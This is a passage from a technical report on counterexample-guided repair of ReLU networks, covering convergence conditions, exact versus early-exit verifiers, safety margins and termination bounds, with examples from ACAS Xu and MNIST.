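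Training a network with two hidden layers can have no solution, even without cuts. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, construct a target function that networks with hidden layers of 4 and 6 neurons can approximate arbitrarily well but never match. The weights diverge along every sequence of networks whose error tends to 0. This error compares both values and slopes over a whole region, so the result does not carry over directly to a loss on a finite sample.

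Weight decay restores the bound by adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss for some small λ > 0. If the loss is never negative and the loss plus penalty equals C at the safe weights θˢ, every global master solution θₖ satisfies ‖θₖ‖² ≤ C/λ. With C = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the norm of the weights is at most 100. The penalty changes the objective slightly, favoring small weights even where they fit the data less well.

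### Convergence conditions for unbounded variables

*Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables*, by Daniel Jungen, Hatim Djelassi and Alexander Mitsos, replaces the boundedness assumptions with weaker ones. In repair, the loop has to rule out only the unsafe weights that satisfy the initial cuts and whose objective value is no higher than that of the best safe repair. The first weaker assumption is that these weights form a bounded set whose closure lies in Θ.

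Another condition limits how sensitive the score is to the weights. For every ε > 0 there must be a distance δ > 0, the same in every round, such that moving the weights by less than δ from θₖ changes the score at the counterexample xₖ by less than ε. The paper also assumes that J satisfies a mild form of continuity and that the search for the worst input is sufficiently accurate.

The proof then uses a covering argument. As long as the violations stay above some fixed size, each cut excludes all the weights within a fixed distance of θₖ. Because the weights are bounded, only finitely many such cuts are possible, so the violations must shrink. Jungen and colleagues conclude that either the loop stops at an optimal solution or its objective values converge to the optimum. If there is no safe solution, the loop proves this after finitely many rounds.

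They also give a condition that is easier to check. The loop converges if the inputs range over a closed and bounded set, a safe solution exists, and the objective J is continuous and grows to infinity with the size of the weights. Distance from the original weights meets the requirements on J, as does a continuous non-negative loss with weight decay.

A training loss without weight decay fails the first condition whenever the original network is unsafe and its loss is no higher than that of the best repair. Rescaled copies of that network are equally unsafe and have the same loss, so the set of weights to rule out is unbounded. For the same reason, one of the paper's computational checks, which maximizes the size of the unsafe weights, would return infinity for a ReLU network.

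In Lemma A.1, only the condition on bounded weights fails, because the weights to rule out are all those above −1. The sensitivity condition holds because a change of t in θ never changes the score by more than t at any input. This is why bounding the weight was enough to repair the example.

Bounding the weights does not always ensure that the algorithm converges to a point that satisfies the constraints. Jungen and colleagues give a problem with one variable between 0 and 2 and an unbounded index set. The solution is 2/3, but the algorithm can produce 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, converging to 1, which violates the constraints. This happens because many indices tie for the largest violation, and if the search returns larger and larger indices, each cut excludes a shorter interval than the last.

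A single ReLU neuron can behave in the same way. In this example, also worked out here, the network computes

$$\max(0,\, w x_1 - x_2) - 1$$

for inputs with x₁ ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2x₁. The repair may change only w, which must lie between 0 and 4, and minimises |w|. The output must be at least 0, which requires w ≥ 3. At any w up to 2, all inputs with x₂ ≥ wx₁ tie for the worst score of −1. Suppose that the search returns these:

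| Round | Weight w | Worst input (x₁, x₂) | Worst score | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | −1 | w ≥ 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | (4, 2) | −1 | w ≥ 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | (8, 6) | −1 | w ≥ 7/8 |

If x₁ keeps doubling, w tends to the unsafe value 1, even though the weight is bounded, the score is continuous and every search is exact. The sensitivity condition fails because a change of t in w can change the score by as much as x₁t, and x₁ has no upper limit.

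When several inputs tie for worst in this way, Jungen and colleagues suggest having the search return the one with the smallest magnitude. In this example, the rule gives inputs with x₁ = 1, and the loop stops at w = 3 after at most three cuts. They also suggest choosing a large number in advance and checking during the run that no counterexample exceeds it.

| Repair problem | Weights to rule out are bounded | Sensitivity condition holds | Result |
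|---|---|---|---|
| Distance as J, bounded inputs, safe weights exist | yes | yes | converges |
| Training loss as J, bounded inputs, no weight bound | no | not in general | no guarantee |
| Lemma A.1 | no | yes | weights diverge |
| Lemma A.1 with −100 ≤ θ ≤ 100 | yes | yes | stops at θ = −1 |
| Single neuron with unbounded inputs | yes | no | can converge to an unsafe weight |

### What a weight box may exclude

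The most direct remedy is to require every weight to lie between −R and R. If the inputs are bounded too, the theorem then applies to any continuous J. In the spike example, setting R = 10 limits the slope of the output to 300, because each of the three neurons contributes at most 10 × 10. If a network raises the output to 0 at one input, the output therefore stays above −1/2 at every input within a distance of 1/600. Each cut thus corrects a small neighbourhood as well as the counterexample.

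But the box may exclude good repairs. In the version of Lemma A.1 with inputs between −100 and 100, the weights with cost 0 start at θ = 101. With R = 50, the loop returns θ = −1, which has cost 1. A box can also exclude all the safe weights, so a report that no repair exists applies only to that box.

Rescaling can sometimes bring a network with large weights inside a small box without changing its function. For example, if a neuron has incoming weight 1000 and outgoing weight 0.001, rescaling can make both weights 1. If both weights are 1000, they cannot both become small, because rescaling keeps their product at one million. The box therefore mainly excludes functions that change very steeply.

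If the final weights lie strictly inside the box, they are also a local minimiser of the problem without the box, though a better repair may exist outside it. If some weights lie on the boundary, the box may have affected the result, and it makes sense to try again with a larger R. A well-chosen bound is still better than a very large one, because the theoretical limit on the number of rounds grows with the size of the box.

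### Continuity and strict requirements

The outputs of a ReLU network are jointly continuous in the weights and inputs, because the network computes them by multiplying, adding and taking maxima. The safety score is also continuous, because it takes differences, minima and maxima of these outputs.

A strict requirement can itself cause a problem. Suppose the score y_c of the correct class must be strictly higher than every other score. No continuous safety score is at least 0 exactly when this requirement holds. Take a sequence of outputs that meet the requirement while the lead of y_c shrinks to 0. Each has a safety score of at least 0, so by continuity the tie in the limit does too, although it violates the requirement.

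A strict requirement can also leave the repair problem without a solution. The earlier network computes θ − x for x between 0 and 1. If its output must be greater than 0, every θ above 1 is safe but θ = 1 is not, so there is no smallest safe weight.

Boetius and colleagues avoid this by allowing ties in their definition of robustness. The safety score is then the minimum of y_c − yᵢ over the other classes i. (Their formula also includes i = c, which keeps the sign correct but prevents the score from ever rising above 0.)

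Whether a tie is acceptable depends on how the system chooses a class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* breaks ties in favour of the smallest index. If classes 1 and 3 both score 7 and the correct class is 3, the input satisfies the robustness property that allows ties, but the system chooses class 1. A safer requirement is y_c ≥ yᵢ + η for a small fixed η > 0, which is closed and guarantees a strict lead. It rejects networks whose lead is positive but smaller than η. The verifier has to check the same requirement as the master problem.

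Strict inequalities are harder to spot in conditional requirements. "If y₁ > 0, then y₂ ≥ 0" means that y₁ ≤ 0 or y₂ ≥ 0, and the maximum of −y₁ and y₂ is a continuous score for it. Changing the condition to y₁ ≥ 0 turns the first alternative into the strict inequality y₁ < 0. Replacing that inequality with y₁ ≤ −η gives a closed requirement that implies the strict one.

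## Finding the worst input, exactly or approximately

The convergence proof uses a worst input only once, to extend safety from a single input to all of X. Most verification tools stop at the first counterexample they find, which may violate the specification only slightly. A repair loop that uses such a tool can converge to unsafe weights, but an approximate search for the worst input can be enough to prevent this.

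### Branch and bound on a ReLU network

Take a single hidden neuron. Suppose that the value a entering its ReLU lies between −1 and 3 for all inputs in X, and that p = max(0, a) is its output. A variable s that must be 0 or 1 turns the ReLU into linear constraints:

$$p \ge 0, \quad p \ge a, \quad p \le 3s, \quad p \le a + 1 - s .$$

They force p = a when s = 1 and p = 0 when s = 0. The numbers 3 and 1 come from the range of a, so the solver must first bound the values entering every neuron. If a never changes sign on X, the neuron does not need the variable s.

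For φ2, the solver adds a variable t, requires t ≥ yᵢ − y₁ for each of the four other advisories, and minimises t. At the minimum, t equals the safety score. For a robustness property, the score is a minimum over the competing classes, so the solver can minimise the lead over each class separately and keep the lowest result.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so there may be 2^300 combinations of zeros and ones. Branch and bound avoids trying them all. It first lets every s take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxation permits outputs that the real neuron can't produce. At a = 0, for example, the true output is 0, but the constraints above allow anything up to 0.75 (with s = 0.25). The minimum of the relaxed problem is therefore only a lower bound on the worst score. To tighten the bound, the solver picks one neuron, splits the problem into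 a part with s = 0 and a part with s = 1, and bounds each part again. It can also split X into smaller boxes, which narrows the range of every neuron.

The score at any input in X is an upper bound on the minimum score. Suppose the solver has split X into halves A and B, with lower bounds of −0.3 and −1.2, and has found an input in A with a score of −0.1. An early-exit verifier returns this input and stops. An optimal verifier continues and might find a score of −1 in B. It can then drop A, where no score is below −0.3, and keep splitting B until no remaining part has a lower bound below the lowest score found.

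If the network is safe, both kinds of search must raise the lower bound to 0 on every part of X. The repair loop doesn't need the exact worst score once these bounds show that it isn't negative.

Boetius and colleagues modified ERAN to run in both modes. ERAN computes bounds layer by layer and passes the remaining problem to the commercial solver Gurobi. In early-exit mode, Gurobi stops at the first input whose score is below zero by more than a small threshold. For ACAS Xu, ERAN also splits the input box and searches the parts in parallel.

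### What current verifiers return

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP gives a good picture of what tool developers aim for. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns none for a timeout and loses 150 for a wrong answer, with no bonus for speed within the time limit. A tool therefore gains nothing by looking for a worse counterexample, since one with a score of −0.001 earns as much as one with a score of −5. The tools run on hardware of equal cost, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose their tools' settings before the organisers made the final test sets public.

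α,β-CROWN won in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, improves them by gradient ascent and combines them with branch and bound. On smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. None of this rules out a search for the worst input, since a tool with good lower bounds already has half of what such a search needs. But in 2023 Boetius and colleagues noted that most available verifiers returned arbitrary counterexamples, and the competition still asks for no more than that.

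The 2026 organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set. Now the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment to check the output. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that report a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the details of the arithmetic can still change how inputs very close to the boundary are classified.

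A repair loop calls the verifier on a series of similar networks, so the verifier can reuse work from earlier rounds, an advantage that the competition doesn't test. It can keep the parts into which it split X in the last round and recompute their bounds, instead of starting again from the whole box. If the new weights change the score by at most c at every input, each lower bound falls by at most c, so every part whose old bound was at least c is still safe and needs no new computation. This helps most in late rounds, when the weights change only a little.

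### Mild counterexamples can lead to unsafe weights

Proposition 4.5 of Boetius and colleagues uses the same problem as the hand-worked example at the start of this report, which is to minimise |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1. If the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the loop needs one cut. If an early-exit verifier instead returns 1/2 − 1/(k + 3) in round k = 0, 1, 2, …, the inputs are 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, and each cut raises θ to the input returned in that round.

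| Round | Weight θ | Counterexample | Its score | Worst score | Share of the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/12 | −5/6 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −1/20 | −3/4 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 1/3 | −1/30 | −7/10 | 1/21 |

Every input in the third column is a counterexample for the weight beside it, so the verifier makes no mistake. But the weights converge to 1/2, and a network with θ = 1/2 violates the requirement at every input above 1/2. The reported violations shrink to 0, while the worst violation shrinks only to 1/2. The problem is otherwise easy because the inputs and weights can both be bounded, the score is linear, and the solver finds the global minimum every time.

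The same error had already appeared in the semi-infinite literature. In 2011, Alexander Mitsos claimed that the lower bounds of a Blankenship–Falk method converge if the search returns any violated constraint. Harwood and colleagues refuted this in 2019 with an example much like the one above. The problem is to maximise a variable v between −1 and 1 subject to 2v ≤ y for all y between −1 and 1, so the best feasible value is −1/2. If the search always returns y = v, each new constraint halves v, which goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and converges to 0. At v = 0, the constraint for y = −1 is still violated by 1. The error does not affect Mitsos's main contribution, a way to compute upper bounds.

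### How good a counterexample has to be

Harwood and colleagues also prove a corrected version. Fix a number α between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, and suppose that every counterexample shows at least that fraction of the worst violation:

$$g(\theta_k, x_k) \le \alpha\, G(\theta_k) < 0 .$$

With bounded, closed sets and continuous functions, the loop then converges just as it does with exact searches.

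The proof needs only a small change. The reported score g(θₖ, xₖ) tends to 0 as it does for the exact algorithm, because that part of the argument never used the fact that xₖ was a worst input. Dividing the inequality above by α gives

$$0 > G(\theta_k) \ge \frac{g(\theta_k, x_k)}{\alpha} ,$$

and the right-hand side tends to 0. The worst score therefore tends to 0 as well, and since G is continuous, every limit of the weights is safe. In the example with θ − x, no fixed α works, because the shares in the last column of the table fall towards 0.

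α can be small, but the same α must hold in every round, including late ones where the worst violation is tiny. A search guaranteed to find at least 1% of the worst violation still leads to a safe limit, though possibly after many more rounds.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't ensure that the loop stops. Suppose a verifier for the θ − x problem tests the midpoint of each interval and splits the interval if it finds no violation there. It returns x = 1/2 first, then 3/4, then 7/8. The violation at each of these points is exactly half of the worst violation at that step, so the weights converge to the safe value 1 but never reach it in exact arithmetic. The exact search would finish after one cut.

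The search may instead guarantee an error of at most a fixed amount e, meaning that the score it returns is never more than e above the worst score. If the loop stops because the search returns no negative score, the worst score is at least −e. If the loop runs forever, the returned scores still tend to 0, so the same bound holds in the limit. The resulting weights therefore violate the property by at most e. If the master problems are solved globally, the weights' objective value is also no higher than that of the best safe repair, and it may be lower because the weights don't have to meet the property fully. If the error shrinks to 0 over the rounds, the limiting weights are safe.

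Only the search's long-run errors affect the violation at the limit. In the table, the search misses the worst score by 5/6 in round 0, but this gap falls towards 1/2, which equals that violation.

Branch and bound can provide the fraction guarantee without running to optimality, because it keeps a lower bound as well as its best input. In the example with halves A and B, the solver had found an input with a score of −1 and had a lower bound of −1.2 on all scores. The violation at that input was therefore at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the worst violation. With α = 0.5, the solver could have stopped at that point.

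An ordinary early-exit verifier can do the same with a few extra calls, using a method worked out here for φ2. Suppose the verifier returns a counterexample with violation v. Lowering the bias of the "clear of conflict" output by 2v raises the safety score by 2v at every input. The verifier is then run on this altered network. If it proves the altered network safe, no input to the original network violates the property by more than 2v, so the counterexample's violation is at least half the worst one. Otherwise, the verifier returns an input whose violation in the original network is more than 2v, and the procedure repeats with that input. The violation more than doubles each time, so if it starts at 0.01 and the worst violation is 10, the procedure needs at most ten extra calls.

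The last of these calls is a proof over all of X and may take a long time. It may still be much faster than an exact search, because the lower bounds only have to reach −2v, not the exact worst score.

The search need not meet the fraction condition in every round. If infinitely many rounds meet it with the same α, the worst score tends to 0 along those rounds, and their weights have a safe limit. Over all rounds, the objective value tends to that of the best safe repair, because it never falls from one round to the next. A loop could therefore use counterexamples that are quick to find in nine rounds out of ten and search thoroughly in the tenth. The weights from the other rounds may stay unsafe, so the user should keep those from the thorough rounds.

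### Approximate searches in convex optimisation

Engineers had met this problem before in convex robust optimisation, where the master problem is easy but the worst case can be hard to find. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, call the search "pessimization" and allow it to be exact or approximate. An approximate search may use a grid, simulated annealing, or a local method run from several random starting points. Their convergence proof assumes an exact search but not convexity, which they need only to keep the master problem tractable.

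Mutapcic and Boyd do not claim that the method solves the problem when the search is approximate. An approximate search can only underestimate the violation, so the loop may stop too early. They advise giving the search an adjustable level of effort and using the maximum for the final check.

They tested the method on a linear program with 50 variables and 100 uncertain constraints, for which a formula gives the true worst case. One version used the formula and the other used a numerical search with a relative accuracy of only 10%. Both versions converged. The exact one was faster, although it added more constraints per round because it caught every violated one. This is weak evidence in favour of approximate searches for neural networks, because the score of a ReLU network can have many false optima where a local search can get stuck. The test problem has none, since each constraint depends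 linearly on an uncertain quantity inside a ball.

Another of their examples shows that a small relative error does not always give the fraction guarantee. In it, an array of 40 antennas with uncertain positions has to suppress signals from unwanted directions. Mutapcic and Boyd compute the worst gain to within 0.76%. The final design has a worst gain of 0.212, so the error can reach 0.0016, which is larger than the loop's stopping tolerance of 0.0001. Because the constraint compares the gain with a threshold, a 0.76% error can hide the entire violation when the gain is near the threshold. In the same way, a search that computes ACAS Xu scores of about 20 to within 1% can miss a violation of 0.2.

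### Repair experiments with different search tools

In 2023, Boetius and colleagues tested whether using the worst counterexamples makes repair faster. They repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks they found to violate φ2 (Katz and colleagues had counted 35). They also ran 50 repairs of a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each repair had to make the classifier robust around 25 training images at once, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03. They concede that properties of this size have no practical relevance, but chose it so that they could run 50 repairs with each tool.

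All runs used the same method to remove counterexamples, and each search returned a single counterexample per round. The comparison therefore measures the quality of the counterexamples and not their number. Each repair had a limit of three hours. The paper and the slides from Boetius's talk give these results:

| | ACAS Xu (34 repairs) | MNIST (50 repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the optimal verifier | 82.5% (28 networks) | 96% |
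| Success with early exit | 100% | 100% |
| Optimal verifier needed fewer rounds | 79% | 56% |
| Early exit needed fewer rounds | 18% | 20% |
| Optimal verifier took less time | 0% | 6% |
| Early exit took less time | 97% | 86% |

The remaining cases were ties, and for time a tie meant a difference of at most 30 seconds.

Using the worst counterexamples did save rounds. The effect on ACAS Xu is clearer than the table suggests, because 18% of 34 networks is six, the number on which the optimal verifier ran out of time. Where both versions succeeded, the optimal one apparently never needed more rounds than early exit. But each exact search took so much longer that early exit was still faster overall in nearly every case.

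The quality of the repaired networks was nearly the same with the optimal verifier and with early exit. On a grid of more than 24 million inputs, excluding the counterexamples, the repaired ACAS Xu networks agreed with the originals on a median of 99.6% of inputs for both verifiers. The repaired MNIST classifiers had a median test accuracy of 97.4% with the optimal verifier and 97.5% with early exit.

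The choice of verifier made little difference on two sets of smaller networks. With either verifier, repair succeeded in 90% of cases for a collision-prediction network with 20 hidden neurons and in 92% of cases for small database-lookup networks.

In further runs, a falsifier searched for violations first, and the early-exit verifier ran only when the falsifier found none. The falsifier, the basic iterative method (BIM), runs a gradient search from ten random starting points. On MNIST, running BIM first gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, against 26% for early exit alone. BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations, which could reduce the number of repair rounds.

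On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks have some. A second falsifier, SpecAttack, did find them. It searches globally, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is tolerable for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. On ACAS Xu, SpecAttack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the repair as a whole sped up by less because the loop sometimes needed more rounds and the final proof sometimes took longer. On MNIST, SpecAttack did worse than early exit alone.

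None of the runs behaved as in Proposition 4.5. Some repairs failed, but only because time ran out or the solver couldn't remove the counterexamples it had, and Boetius and colleagues saw no unusually high numbers of rounds. One likely reason is that the proposition requires a verifier that keeps choosing inputs just beyond the last cut, and an actual search doesn't tend to do this. The experiments also required scores of at least 10⁻⁴ at the known counterexamples, instead of 0. Such a margin makes any counterexample sufficient, so the experiments didn't test the loop to which the proposition applies.

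The timings come from one verifier with two settings, run on small networks in 2023. Faster verifiers shorten an exact search, and on larger networks the master problem may take a larger share of the total time. Both changes would favour the method that needs fewer rounds, so the comparison could have a different result today.

### Why the last search needs a verifier

Cuts from a falsifier can't harm the repair loop, because no cut excludes a safe network, whichever tool proposed the input. A badly chosen input only makes the cut less useful.

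Stopping, however, requires a global solution of the inner problem, as *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) notes for semi-infinite programs in general. A falsifier can't provide one. Because BIM failed on ACAS Xu, a loop that relied on it to decide when to stop would have returned most of those networks unchanged and reported them as safe.

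If the verifier runs only after the falsifier fails, it never runs when the falsifier finds an input that slightly violates the constraint in every round. The weights may then converge to an unsafe limit, as in Proposition 4.5. Running a search with a guaranteed fraction in every tenth round prevents this.

Rounding errors also cause difficulty in the last round. If J is the distance from the original weights, the repair that minimizes J has a worst score of exactly 0, since otherwise the weights could move a little closer to the original ones and still be safe. The loop therefore approaches the borderline cases that are hard to judge in VNN-COMP. A verifier may compute a score of −10⁻⁶ at an input where the master problem's solver computes +10⁻⁶. The loop then receives a counterexample it has already handled, adds the same cut again and gets the same weights back.

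## Safety margins and the number of steps

The master problem can require g(θ, x) ≥ δ at every known counterexample, where δ > 0 is a small margin such as 0.01, while the verifier still checks only that g(θ, x) ≥ 0 on X. The loop then stops after finitely many steps, even if the problem is not convex and the verifier returns counterexamples that violate the constraint only slightly. The margin also prevents rounding errors from causing repeated cuts.

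### Why the loop must stop

Suppose that the verifier returns a counterexample xₖ for the weights θₖ. The score at xₖ is negative under θₖ, and all later weights must raise it to at least δ:

$$g(\theta_k, x_k) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g(\theta_l, x_k) \ge \delta \quad \text{whenever } l > k .$$

Let L be a number such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d at every input in X. Raising the score by more than δ then requires moving the weights by more than δ/L, so each new weight vector lies more than δ/L from all earlier ones.

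A bounded region has room for only finitely many such vectors. Suppose that there are p weights and that the loop stays inside a ball of radius R. Draw a ball of radius δ/(2L) around each weight vector. These small balls do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius R + δ/(2L). Volume grows with the p-th power of the radius, so if there are N weight vectors,

$$N \left(\frac{\delta}{2L}\right)^p \le \left(R + \frac{\delta}{2L}\right)^p, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad N \le \left(1 + \frac{2RL}{\delta}\right)^p .$$

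Without a margin, a counterexample with a violation of one billionth may barely move the weights, and infinitely many such moves can add up to only a short distance. A margin of δ forces even this counterexample to move the weights by more than δ/L.

The argument makes these assumptions:

- The weights stay in a bounded region, for example because J is the distance from the original weights or because the master problem includes a weight box.
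- A finite L exists. If the weights and inputs are bounded, every ReLU network has one.
- The master step returns weights that satisfy all the cuts. They need not minimise J.
- Some weights in the region are safe with margin δ, meaning that their worst score is at least δ.

If the last assumption fails, the loop still ends, but it may end at a master problem with no solution. That would prove only that no weights in the region have margin δ. Some weights there may still be safe with a smaller margin.

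Rounding errors weaken the argument only slightly. If the solver and the verifier each compute scores to within e, the argument still holds with δ − 2e in place of δ. For δ = 10⁻⁴ and e = 10⁻⁶, δ − 2e is 2% smaller than δ.

### A missing factor in the published bound

Mutapcic and Boyd prove a bound of this kind for robust optimisation. Their loop requires g ≥ 0 at known counterexamples and stops once the worst violation is at most a tolerance V. Subtracting δ from the safety score turns the loop with a margin into theirs, with V = δ. But their final design may violate the requirement by up to V, while the loop with a margin produces a network that meets it.

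The analysis assumes an exact search, but its proof needs only a counterexample whose violation exceeds V. After the shift by δ, every counterexample meets this condition, so an early-exit verifier, which stops at the first counterexample it finds, is sufficient.

In the notation used here, they state the bound as (1 + RL/V)^p, without the factor 2. Their proof draws balls of *diameter* V/L around the points but computes the balls' volume as if V/L were the *radius*. The printed bound can fail, as an example worked out here shows. Let θ and x lie between −1 and 1, let the score be max(θ − x, −0.11), and minimise θ with V = 0.1. Then R = L = 1, so the printed bound allows at most 11 rounds with a violation above V.

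The loop starts at θ = −1, where all inputs from −0.89 upwards tie for the worst score of −0.11. If the search always returns the smallest tied input, each cut raises θ by 0.11, and the violation exceeds 0.1 in 18 rounds before the loop stops at θ = 0.98. The corrected bound is 21.

### The two endless runs with a margin

In the one-bias network, the plain loop approaches the safe bias of 1 without reaching it. With a margin, each cut gives

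$$b_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \delta + b_k}{2} .$$

The bias now approaches 1 + δ and passes 1 on the way. After k cuts it equals (1 + δ)(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). For δ = 0.01, the bias is 0.9942 after six cuts and 1.0021 after seven, so the loop stops there.

The early-exit example requires θ − x ≥ 0 for all x between 0 and 1, and mild counterexamples lead the plain loop to the unsafe weight 1/2. With a safety margin δ, the loop sets the new weight to x + δ after each counterexample x. Since x must be greater than the current θ, each cut raises θ by more than δ. For δ = 0.01, the loop needs at most 100 cuts, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

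The repair stops much sooner with the sequence from the original proof (1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on). After eight cuts the weight is 0.41, and the next input in the sequence, about 0.409, is no longer a counterexample. The verifier in the proof by Boetius and colleagues then returns x = 1, and the ninth cut gives the safe weight 1.01.

| Margin δ | Cuts in the one-bias network | Final bias | Most cuts possible in the early-exit example |
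|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.0313 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 1.0021 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 1.00004 | 10,000 |

A verifier that always returns an input just above the current weight comes close to the numbers in the last column, while an exact search needs one cut. So with a margin, the method terminates whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, but the choice can still greatly affect the number of steps.

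### Mitsos's restriction of the right-hand side

Semi-infinite programming already had a method based on such a margin. Turan and colleagues note that the Blankenship–Falk algorithm may not produce a feasible point in finitely many steps, so global solvers combine it with a technique that does. Alexander Mitsos published one such technique in 2011, which replaces the 0 on the right-hand side of g ≥ 0 with a positive number ε that plays the role of δ.

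The code for the method in Mitsos (2009), *Global optimization of semi-infinite programs via restriction of the right-hand side*, solves two master problems in each round, each with its own list of cuts. The first has no margin and is the usual Blankenship–Falk step. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the objective value of any safe solution. The second requires g ≥ ε, with ε = 1 at the start. If its solution is unsafe, the code adds the counterexample to the second list and keeps ε. If the solution is safe, or if there is none, the code halves ε. It stops when the objective value of the best safe solution found so far is at most 0.001 above the lower bound.

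On the one-bias network, the second master problem finds a safe bias in round 2. The cut at x = 0 with ε = 1 is 2b − 1 ≥ 1, which gives b = 1, the best repair. The first margin leads exactly to the optimum only by luck. The lower bound rises through 0, 1/2, 3/4 and so on, and the code stops in round 11, when the bound is close enough to 1.

*Global optimization of generalized semi-infinite programs* (Mitsos and Tsoukalas, 2014) extends the method to problems in which the set of constraints depends on the variables. Its proof that only finitely many solutions can be unsafe while ε stays the same doesn't use a constant L. If there were infinitely many, some would be arbitrarily close together, because the variables lie in a closed and bounded set. But the scores of any two differ by more than ε at the earlier one's counterexample, which contradicts continuity.

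The method also guarantees a nearly optimal solution if there is a Slater point, meaning one that satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, whose objective value is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. After enough halvings, ε is smaller than the room at the Slater point, so the point satisfies every cut with margin ε. The master problem then can't return a solution with a higher objective value than the Slater point's.

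Mitsos's code accepts only four solvers, all of which guarantee global solutions, and its example has two variables. A repair tool can't rely on global solutions for thousands of weights, so it loses the lower bound and the guarantee on the objective value. It can still halve the margin whenever the solver fails to find suitable weights. For any fixed margin, the termination argument holds as long as the solver's weights satisfy the cuts.

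### How large the bound is for a network

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights. If RL/δ is only 10, the bound is 21^13305, or about 10^17592 steps. With R = L = 1 and a margin of 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 10^57225. L is probably larger than 1 in practice, because the later layers can amplify a change in the first one.

Mutapcic and Boyd remark that actual runs need far fewer iterations than their bound allows. In a general semi-infinite problem, however, the number of cuts can grow exponentially with p, the dimension of θ. Suppose x also has p dimensions and the score is the distance between x and θ, minus 1. Each cut then excludes only a ball of radius 1 + δ. If the weights with the lowest objective value fill a ball of twice that radius and X contains this ball, all of them are unsafe, and the loop needs at least 2^p cuts to exclude them.

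A bound based on the number of inputs, also derived here, is usually better because networks usually have far fewer inputs than weights. Let xₖ and xₗ be two counterexamples with k < l. Under the later weights θₗ, the score is at least δ at xₖ, because θₗ satisfies that cut, and negative at xₗ. Suppose that, for all weights the loop visits, moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most S·d. Then the two counterexamples are more than δ/S apart, so each cut keeps every input within δ/S of its counterexample safe for the rest of the run.

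If X has n dimensions and fits into a ball of radius r, the volume argument now allows at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2rS}{\delta}\right)^n$$

cuts. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a ratio rS/δ of 10 gives about 4.1 million cuts instead of 10^17592 steps. Scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down doesn't affect this bound, because S depends only on the functions that the networks compute. Narrow spikes do affect it, since they make S large.

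Even this bound is too weak to be useful in practice. With rS = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴, it allows about 3 × 10²⁶ cuts. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, it allows more than 10^1036 cuts even when rS/δ is only 10.

### The satisfaction constant in SpecRepair

The version of SpecRepair that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe requires only that known counterexamples meet the property, and it ends the loop after a fixed number of repair steps. In their 2023 comparison of verifiers, Boetius and colleagues limited the running time but not the number of steps. But they did require a margin at known counterexamples, a score of 10⁻⁴, which is SpecRepair's "satisfaction constant".

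This margin partly explains why the loop terminates in practice even with an early-exit verifier. The paper leaves that question open and doesn't present the margin as an answer. It introduces a similar margin of 0.01 for linear regression models, but gives floating-point error as the reason.

The explanation depends on the assumptions listed above, and the experiments did not guarantee all of them. Boetius and colleagues mention no bound on the weights, although a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at most 500 iterations per training run on ACAS Xu make large jumps unlikely. The master step failed in some runs. On the two sets of smaller networks, success rates ranged from 88% to 94% depending on the search tool, because training sometimes couldn't remove the counterexamples from one tool but could remove those from another.

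The margin also can't explain why the repairs were fast. They finished within hours, but the bounds allow runs too long for any computer to complete. A cut probably corrects a much larger neighbourhood than the bound guarantees. Repeating the experiments with a satisfaction constant of 0 would show how much the margin contributes.

### What a margin costs

If the loop stops when run without a margin, it returns an optimal repair. Adding a margin δ makes the cuts exclude some safe weights, so the repair may no longer be optimal. If the solver finds global solutions, the repair's objective value lies between that of the best safe repair and that of the best repair with margin δ.

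For the ACAS Xu properties φ1 and φ2, these two values of J are close. Lowering the bias of the "clear of conflict" output by δ raises the safety score by δ at every input. Making this change to any safe network therefore gives a network at distance δ that is safe with margin δ. If J is the distance from the original weights, requiring the margin raises J by at most δ.

The 2023 experiments used a training loss and did not compare margins. But averaged over the test grid, the outputs of the repaired ACAS Xu networks differed from the originals by a median of 0.10 to 0.11, about a thousand times the margin. Retraining therefore probably changed the networks far more than the margin did.

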